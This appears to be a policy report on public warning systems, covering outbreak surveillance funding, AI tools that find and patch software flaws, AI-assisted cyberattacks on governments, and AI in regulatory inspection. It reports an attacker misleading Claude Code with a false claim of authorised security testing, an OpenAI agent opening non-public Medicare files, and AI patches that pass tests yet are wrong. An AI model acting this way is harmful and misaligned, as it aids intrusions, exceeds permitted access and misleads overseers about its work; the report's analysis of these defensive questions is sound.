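Officials pointed to an existing unit that coordinates the agencies responsible for people, livestock and wildlife. The unit had planned a working group on surveillance but paused the plan because of competing priorities, including a parasite that threatens cattle. Coordination that relies on agreement can easily stop when another emergency comes along.

Some warnings never reach the people who need them, and a health department cannot act on results it never receives, however good the sequencing. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found that at least some data from airport screening do not routinely go to the nearest cities. Some sewage programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak.

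Better procedures could reduce some of the delay between warning and action at low cost. Adalja and colleagues suggest time targets for getting from sample to result and from result to public health action. In Colorado, the University of Denver (2026) has helped develop standard templates, notification protocols and guidance on interpreting sewage data, partly to prevent delays.

Colorado's record against the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification and early response is mixed. The infected family was spreading measles by 25 July at the latest, so even the weak positive on 9 August came at least 15 days into the outbreak, more than twice the seven days allowed. Notification was quick, since the county heard about the strong positive on the day the result arrived. Jensen and colleagues don't say when the early response was completed, so it is unclear whether Colorado met the last limit.

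Doctors sometimes report an illness before it appears in surveillance data. CDC officials, outside experts and public health associations all told GAO that surveillance still relies on "astute clinicians", who may telephone the health department when they see a strange illness. In the Wisconsin case that the sewage test missed, the state had laboratory confirmation three days after the patient's rash began. Officials can also learn from a doctor's call whom to isolate and interview. But this kind of warning depends on patients seeing a doctor, which many people in the Oregon community were reluctant to do.

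AI might shorten some of the later steps, for example by drafting alerts or combining contact lists. The CDC already uses an AI model called Rosetta to look for unusual strains in genomic data, according to GAO, but that is another detection tool. Mesa County needed 32 people for its investigation, and much of their work was talking to patients and their contacts.

### Money for the alarm and for the response

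From 2020 to 2025 the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, mostly from emergency funds. According to Adalja and colleagues, this paid for some 1,500 sampling sites, covering about 45 per cent of the population, as well as airport testing and research. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027, which would be 81 per cent below the 2020 to 2025 average. If the number of sites fell in proportion, about 290 would remain.

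States may find it hard to make up the difference. Colorado's programme depends entirely on federal money, which runs until 2029, and its manager told the Arizona Daily Star that some other states need funds to last another year. Adalja and colleagues want the $360 million restored. Based on the anthrax model, though, a health department that gets more alarms but has no one to investigate them may be no quicker to act. Moving money from surveillance to response could be sensible in some places, but cutting surveillance without moving the money does not help responders.

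Prevention competes for the same money, and it works without a warning. Only one of the seven recognised patients in Mesa County had a record of measles vaccination. Screening DNA orders is one way to prevent outbreaks of engineered pathogens. If it works, there is no outbreak to detect or respond to. But screening can't stop measles or any other natural virus, and an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen.

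Screening and sewage surveillance would ideally fail for different reasons, but a well-disguised gene might get past both because both often rely on similarity to known sequences. Tracking sequences that quickly become more common from week to week would be a more independent check.

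## Can AI find and repair flaws in government software before attackers exploit them?

Unlike a health agency, which can't detect a virus before someone catches it, a government department can look for flaws in its software before anyone attacks. AI models have become very good at finding them. By autumn 2026 they had found thousands of flaws in programs that governments use, but programmers had fixed only a small share of those that companies had disclosed.

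### From a suspicion to a repair

Suppose a benefits office has a program that reads the forms people upload, and the program mishandles some unusual files. The office, or whoever maintains the program, has six things to do:

1. **Find the flaw.** The older automatic method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and records which ones make it crash. A language model can also read the code and work out where it departs from what the programmer intended.
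2. **Confirm it.** Someone reproduces the problem on a test machine, usually with an input that triggers it every time.
3. **Rank it.** A flaw that anyone on the internet can reach is more urgent than the same flaw in a tool that six employees use.
4. **Write a patch.**
5. **Test the patch.** The program must still work, and the input from the second step must no longer cause trouble.
6. **Report it to the maintainer,** the person or team responsible for the program, who decides whether to accept the patch and release it.

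AI now does the first two steps well and often drafts a usable patch. Ranking is harder to automate because it depends on where a department runs the program and what data the program can access. MeriTalk reports that Jay Gazlay of CISA therefore urges agencies to keep full inventories of their systems and to ask suppliers for a list of the components in each product. People still do much of the checking and make nearly all of the final decisions.

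### DARPA's contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested most of this sequence in public. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to work for about 143 hours without human help, and each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, some of them important in healthcare. Some of the 53 challenges covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change to one. A patch earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Late or inaccurate answers reduced the score.

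Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which is easy to mistake for the cost per patched flaw. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the team that came second, shows that a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed at the same task. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models and patched 54 different flaws (43 planted and 11 real), or about $6,600 per patched flaw, excluding salaries.

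In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 real flaws (ones the organisers had not planted), with patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Their analysis is the fullest available, though several of them competed in the contest or helped to run it.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, on the same programs under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly by using language models to analyze what the code did. But they missed some that the fuzzer found, often because their systems ran out of disk space or could not handle an unusual program.

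Team Atlanta won with 393 points against 219 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running after those of its two closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues think that a system using only basic techniques would have come in the top three if it had worked throughout. A ministry considering such a system should probably give more weight to who will keep it running than to how sophisticated it is.

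### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI tools a proof of each planted flaw and asked for a patch. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a model from early 2025. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced a patch that passed all the automatic checks, but human reviewers found that it had correctly patched only 33 of them.

Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One patch to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which none of the program's tests covered. A patch to a tax system could similarly cause it to miscalculate a few thousand bills and still pass every test.

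Using the language model cost about $120 with Claude Code and $222 with the other tool. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to read a patch to find out whether it is bad.

Among the top five finalists, the share of patches that were correct ranged from 23 to 100 per cent, with Team Atlanta at 84. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, run the fuzzer again on the patched program or have a language model criticise the patch. A government buyer could ask a supplier which of these checks its product performs.

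### What Glasswing has found and what maintainers have fixed

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for its Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

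Anthropic itself also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Of those 6,202, 1,752 were checked, mostly by six outside security firms. The checks found that 90.6 per cent were real and that 62.4 per cent deserved the rating. The firms work with Anthropic, so the checks were not fully independent, but they suggest that the flaws Mythos rates as serious are seldom false alarms, though it quite often overstates their severity.

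*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings more critically, about five months after the launch. Patrick Garrity works at VulnCheck, a company that sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first. The May figures below for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists.

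| | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,560 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes partly to timing, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation was weaker by the time Garrity looked. Even if all 421 fixes on the dashboard were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of the flaws reported by then. Anthropic also said that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and that many are overloaded, and both reasons still apply.

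Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. He also doubts Anthropic's more recent claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, since the 247 make up only 9 per cent of the ledger and most of the rest are still waiting for a maintainer, which keeps the fixed total low.

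His evidence on severity is stronger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. With so many flaws rated high or critical, Claude's ratings hardly help anyone choose what to fix first.

Individual projects can get worse results than average. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, received five findings from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false.

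Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic releases so few details that outsiders have to trust it, and he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But slow repair therefore also delays any independent check of what the model found.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

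OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions. In August 2026 the company added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. The company doesn't name the products or say how many of these flaws have been fixed. Outside sources have confirmed at least one other finding, a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google repaired.

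A model that is better at finding flaws can be worse at explaining them. In one of OpenAI's tests, which scored both discovery and the written report, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it was built on. OpenAI thinks this was because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Such reports would leave more work for the maintainer.

OpenAI started a second scheme, *Patch the Planet* (2026), in June to reduce that work. Security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help with the patches. OpenAI says more than 30 open-source projects have agreed to take part, including curl and the programming language Python.

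The best-known case so far involves PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that a researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in it, and that the security company Wiz independently found that flaw and another. PHP's maintainers, the two companies and several governments' agencies spent two months preparing before the maintainers released patches on 21 October. The same day, CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, warned that early exploits were already circulating. AI and coordination produced a patch before any known attack, but organisations running PHP had very little time to install it.

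### What governments have found in their own code

CISA's audit of American government code is potentially the most important public programme of this kind, but the agency has published almost nothing about it. In July 2026, sources told Reuters that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which assesses security and stages hacking exercises across government, was scanning code with Mythos. Two of them said the scans had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, and there were no figures on how many had been repaired. Officials had also considered using the model to scan agencies' networks, according to Kelley.

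If the audit's results matched those of Glasswing's open-source scan, about 906 of every 1,000 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical would be real, and 624 would deserve the rating. But old government code may be very different from popular open-source projects, which many outsiders have already examined. The number of flaws found also wouldn't show whether the software had become safer unless somebody published the number fixed.

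Gazlay said on 28 October that his team at CISA had used a frontier model on a widely used product and discovered that a seemingly minor flaw, which could interrupt a service, could also let an attacker run their own code. MeriTalk's account doesn't name the model or the product. The example suggests that AI can help rank flaws on technical questions, such as how much damage each could do.

The British government says the Dromos pilot found more than 1,300 security flaws, or about 72 per department. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyberdefence agency, has also published a blueprint called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses while others defended the same systems in real time. The agency's head expects AI to first expose organisations that have neglected basic security.

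In a smaller programme, the US health department works with Trail of Bits to look for flaws in medical devices. A Trail of Bits engineer told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many of them by working closely with hospitals and their suppliers, but he did not say how many.

### More reports than people can handle

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. Anthropic also has a backlog, because people check most findings before reporting them. In about five months, 9.8 per cent of the findings reached a maintainer. At that rate, the rest would take nearly four more years, even if the model found nothing new. Waiting also wastes effort, because some flaws are patched before Anthropic reports them. Garrity found 18 such cases.

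False reports make the queue much longer. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week, and needs one hour to reject a false report and four to deal with a real one. If nine reports in ten are false, the maintainer spends 13 hours per repair and fixes three flaws a month. If only one in ten is false, each repair takes just over four hours, and the maintainer fixes about ten. More accurate models can therefore help a lot, but if 50 real reports arrive that month, about 40 will still have to wait.

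The public catalogue of flaws is under similar pressure. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which CISA sponsors, gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can identify it the same way. The programme published more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026, and one forecast puts the year's total at about 96,000, or some 260 a day, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). CISA attributes part of the growth to AI and worries that the entries are uneven in quality. If an entry omits which versions of a program are affected, every department has to find out for itself.

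This work is vulnerable to contract problems and staff departures. The programme went through a contracting crisis in 2025, and a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would put CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws for almost six years, is leaving the agency and will start a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

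The White House's answer is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump ordered in June and that opened in July. It confirms reports from AI tools, merges duplicates and passes them to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. Merging duplicates will matter more as more people run similar models on the same code. However, companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle doesn't order them to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

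A clearinghouse can shorten the queue by removing unnecessary reports, but it does not add people to write patches. Anthropic says it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, which is probably where the money would now do the most good.

### How far it helps to own the code

AI has revived the argument that defenders have advantages of their own. The people who write a program have its source code, its tests and colleagues who know how it works. They can scan every change before release, so that users never run the flawed version. This is a response to the old argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must guard everything.

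The contest gives this some support. Of the 22 planted flaws that the teams' systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 were in challenges that showed a recent change to the code. Developers who scan each change as they make it give the AI the same kind of help. Anthropic also says its customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they did not have to wait for a volunteer. And in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database software that only attackers knew about, early enough for it to be patched before they used it. Google called this the first case of its kind.

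But governments didn't write much of the software they run. A ministry that buys a commercial product usually has no source code to scan and must wait for the supplier's patch. It can scan open-source software, but so can an attacker. Two parties found the same PHP flaw independently, and a third could have found it without telling anyone.

Scanning also leaves some flaws behind. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its owner finds and fixes 86. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining 14, the chance of finding at least one is 77 per cent (1 − 0.9^14). That chance is much lower if the attacker uses the same model in the same way, because the owner has already fixed what the attacker would find. How much the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap in practice is unknown, but the potential overlap is a good reason for defenders to rescan their code as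 soon as a new model comes out.

The advantage is smallest for old systems. Power grids, hospitals and waterworks often use custom equipment on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the tools would work for them, and others could not get permission. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI may help well-resourced defenders while organisations with little money and ageing software fall further behind. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups that include local governments and infrastructure operators, but a town that gets a free scan still needs someone willing to change the code.

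CISA would rather have suppliers remove whole classes of flaw at the source. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5 per cent of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. For example, rewriting a program in a language that prevents memory errors removes flaws that no scanner has found yet. But rewriting can take years and be expensive, and suppliers have been slow to keep voluntary pledges to build safer products.

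If nobody can safely change a program, a department can cut it off from the internet or put it in a separate part of the network. CERT-EU gave similar advice to organisations that could not patch PHP immediately. Either step requires an accurate list of what the department runs. Some departments don't have one, and many AI scanners cannot supply it.

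## Are AI-assisted attacks faster than governments can patch and respond?

Until a department installs a patch, it can avoid damage only if no attacker gets in or if it catches the intruder in time. In the autumn of 2026, some AI-assisted intruders gained administrator-level control within three hours of choosing a target. The European Commission needed four days to confirm that it was under attack.

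### How fast AI is getting better at hacking

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' progress in hacking by the length of the tasks they can complete alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length nearly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows almost sixfold at the faster one.

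Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. The test is also running out of hard tasks, since only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a somewhat slower doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

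AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step test that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 of the 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the test in six of ten attempts and also completed a range built around industrial equipment.

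AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it the first time the institute used it, in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it.

Results are less dramatic when the security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

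### What a range without defenders leaves out

AISI's ranges have had no security team or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. It can therefore try one easily detected method after another until something works, which would be risky in a ministry where someone was monitoring for attacks. The Last Ones range also starts with the attacker already inside the network.

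Even a small chance of discovery at each step greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would get through all of them only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). A model that finishes the undefended range in six attempts out of ten would then succeed in about 12 per cent of attempts. An attacker who tried 20 such networks would still expect to take control of about two.

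The example assumes that defenders act on an alarm before the attacker's next step, which is hard when the attack lasts only a few hours. AISI's tests also understate the models' abilities in some ways, because AISI limits how much computing the models can use. It called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". So a range can show that a model has the skills for an attack, but it gives little evidence of how often the attack would work on a well-defended network.

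### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including government agencies, and had succeeded against a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes produced false results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

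A year later, much less skilled attackers could do something similar. ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. The user states a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the attack. A developer released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

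ARTEX relies on outside models, and the attackers mostly choose cheap Chinese ones that don't refuse to help with attacks. So governments are already struggling with attacks that don't require models nearly as capable as those at the top of AISI's charts.

The success rate per target seems to be low. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found one Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) gives a far higher figure for the same group, about 140 breaches in 11 days. In another campaign, attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems through a backup service, and investigators confirmed at least 162 break-ins, or 7 per cent. Even that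 rate is enough for attackers because each attempt costs so little.

Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn:

| Victim | Detected or announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Detected 22 October | Confirmed as an attack on 26 October; most applications restored by 19 November |
| Canada's export-permit system | Detected 25 November | Taken offline, then restored on 28 November |
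| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Announced 27 November | Some online services still down on 1 December |

The Commission's dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) and WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), and Canada's from Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). None of the three governments has said when the intruders first got in, so outsiders can't calculate the full response time. The four days the Commission took to confirm its attack are worryingly long, at 32 times the three hours in the FBI's fastest cases.

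All three responded by switching systems off, which protects data but causes some of the disruption an attacker would. The Commission's staff reportedly had trouble with payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). In Britain, pensions and benefits were still paid, but some people could not attend appointments or report a change in their circumstances.

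How much AI contributed is less certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the British attack AI-enabled, while his office said only that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found that they exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

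### Installing patches in time

If attackers mostly use known flaws, defenders need to patch them before attackers can exploit them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw in 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 54 per cent of the flaws it studied in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let staff log in from home. The median time to fix them was 32 days.

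Both figures predate ARTEX, and the gap has probably widened since. When PHP's maintainers released their patches in October 2026, early exploits were circulating the same day. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's more recent data began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

A simple model shows what slow installation costs. Suppose an organisation patches half of its remaining vulnerable systems in each fixed period. Then:

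exposed share = 2^(−days until attacks start ÷ days to patch half)

If attacks start on day 5, 89 per cent of systems are still exposed when it takes 30 days to patch half of them, compared with 31 per cent when it takes three days.

| Time to patch half | Exposed if attacks start on day 1 | On day 5 | On day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 71% |
| 10 days | 93% | 71% | 35% |
| 3 days | 79% | 31% | 3% |
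| 1 day | 50% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

The faster organisation also closes the remaining gaps sooner. After attacks begin on day 5, the slow organisation's systems stay exposed for an average of about 39 days, compared with about 1.4 days for the fast one's. Patching ten times as fast therefore cuts total exposure by a factor of 28.

Finding flaws faster does not shorten this period. It can make matters worse, because once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw, and AI helps them do it. Installing patches faster helps with every flaw that has a patch, no matter who found it.

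The model understates the risk to defenders in one respect, since an intruder may need only one unpatched machine. If a department has 1,000 unpatched machines and patches half of those remaining every three days, it would take about 30 days to get down to the last one. It should therefore start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach. If attacks start before the patch exists, installing it quickly can only limit the damage.

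Hurried patching has its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. In November 2026, some technology experts blamed rushed repairs for outages at American banks and a nationwide halt to flights, according to Outlook India's *AI Used In Cyberattack On European Commission, EU Confirms*. That remains unproven, and Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that investigators had found technical causes for several of that month's disruptions but that others were still unclear. An organisation can reduce the danger by installing a patch on a few machines first and waiting some hours before installing it on the rest, which is a short delay if the alternative is waiting a month.

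### AI on a live network

When a patch comes too late, defenders have to find the intruder. Suppose an employee's account logs in from a new country at 3 a.m., opens hundreds of files and then creates an administrator account. Ordinary security software might raise three separate alerts among thousands that day. An AI model can link the three and move them to the top of the queue. It can disconnect the employee's laptop, then search the logs for how the intruder got the password and which other machines the account reached.

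ARTEX should be a good target for this kind of tool because it is noisy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), it sends bursts of automated requests that may well set off alerts, but it often finishes before defenders can organise a response. In such a case, detection may take minutes, and most of the delay comes from people deciding what to do.

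There is little independent evidence on how much AI helps. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Microsoft researchers studied organisations that had adopted the company's AI assistant for security teams. Adoption was associated with a 30 per cent fall in the average time to resolve an incident, though the researchers could not show that the assistant caused it. Even if it did, the same reduction would cut the Commission's four days to just under three. The Commission refused to say whether it had used AI to defend itself, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026).

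To keep up with an intruder who needs three hours, software would have to act without waiting for a person, and it will sometimes be wrong. If a hospital has 5,000 machines and the software wrongly disconnects one in 10,000 from the network each day, it would make a mistake every two days on average. Disconnecting an office laptop would lose someone a morning's work, but disconnecting the machine that runs the prescription system could harm patients.

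The rule for acting on outbreak alarms also applies here. If one alert in ten is real and isolating a laptop costs £100, doing it automatically is worthwhile when a real intrusion would cause more than £1,000 of harm. Shutting down the prescription system costs £200,000, so it would have to prevent more than £2 million of harm when the intrusion is real. It makes sense to automate cheap steps that are easy to reverse and have someone on call at night for the rest. An attacker who understands the rules could also trigger a false alarm to make the hospital shut down its own equipment.

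Some intrusions never trigger an alarm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September. It is unclear whether the agency responsible had noticed by then. If it hadn't, detection took about three months and depended on OpenAI reporting the intrusion, which a spy or criminal would not have done.

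### Hospitals, councils and small utilities

Many public bodies have old software and no full-time security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls them trailing-edge organisations. Some have been fairly safe because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time, and the paper argues that AI will change this.

Suppose a criminal has a 5 per cent chance of extorting $100,000 from a small hospital, so an attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If the attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the criminal will choose another target. But if AI cuts the cost to $500, the hospital becomes a good target even though its defences are no worse. The paper adds that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI will also produce exploits sooner.

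The FBI's findings on ARTEX fit this argument. The program lets people with minimal expertise attack many organisations at once, and it is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals. South Korean police arrested seven people accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

American bodies of this kind have relied on CISA for free scans and advice. The agency shrank from about 3,400 people to 2,400 in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from its 2026 budget. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which states and towns exchange warnings and get help with incidents. AI may let the remaining staff scan more networks, but a small waterworks usually also needs a person to explain the results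 and help install the fix.

Britain has a similar problem. Its government has admitted that it will miss its target of securing all public bodies against known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK’s Benefits Department Pulls Online Services After Cyber Incident* (2026). Futurescot reports that the NCSC plans to run its Cyber Shield nationally. A shared service like this could suit councils that will never hire their own analysts, if they let it make changes on their networks.

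### Can defenders keep the advantage?

The NCSC thinks defenders can keep the advantage if they prepare, and its own findings partly support this. If AI-assisted attacks still rely on old weaknesses, familiar measures such as installing updates promptly and strictly controlling who can log in should still stop many of them. Defenders may not always need the newest model either. The UK government reports that in a British trial of AI in government cyberdefence, many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well when the teams gave them narrow, well-designed tasks.

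Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for security and audit staff, is more pessimistic. He told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations in every sector are falling behind attackers and will continue to do so until they deploy AI as fast as criminals do. AISI sees no evidence that the growth in attack capabilities will slow. In December it also reported that the two OpenAI models it tested had carried out original security research, something it had not seen models do before. If attackers get models like these, they will depend less on old flaws, and the NCSC's best argument will weaken.

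For now, the two sides disagree more about whether public bodies will do what they already know they should than about technology, and the pessimists have the better evidence. The NCSC's optimism depends on patching within days, but Verizon's median patching time was about a month, and the British government expects to miss a deadline more than three years away. A well-run ministry can probably stay ahead of ARTEX and its successors, but a typical council probably can't without outside help. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would show how much a competent defence slows the best models.

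## Can AI help regulators catch more violations?

Regulators seldom have to respond within hours, as network defenders do, but they oversee far more sites than they can inspect. Under the Clean Water Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect fewer than 10 per cent of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). AI can help regulators choose which sites to inspect. In a national field test, hazardous-waste inspections chosen by a model found severe violations nearly twice as often as those chosen by the EPA. But someone still has to act on a violation once it is found, and governments and companies respond to only about one in eight of the United Nations' satellite alerts about methane leaks.

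### Ranking, searching and reading

Regulators use AI to predict where violations are likely, find them in images or records, and read company filings. England's Environment Agency plans to rank waste sites by risk and search their paperwork for signs of crime, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). Suppose a site reports taking in 10,000 tonnes of waste in a year and sending out 2,000, but has room to store only 1,000. The other 7,000 tonnes may have been dumped illegally. Subtraction is enough to catch that site, but machine learning helps when the pattern is less obvious. Financial regulators can similarly search share trades for accounts that repeatedly buy just before a takeover becomes public.

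A ranking covers only the sites on the agency's list, so it misses illegal dumps, which have no permit. The Environment Agency's 2025 survey estimated that only 27 per cent of waste crimes are reported to the agency. Image models can help find unlisted sites, since they can pick out facilities such as large animal farms in aerial photographs.

### How a model ranks sites for inspection

The EPA's hazardous-waste model is a well-documented example. Greenstone (2018), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*, explains how the University of Chicago and the agency built and tested it. The process has five steps, though the numbers in step 4 are only an illustration:

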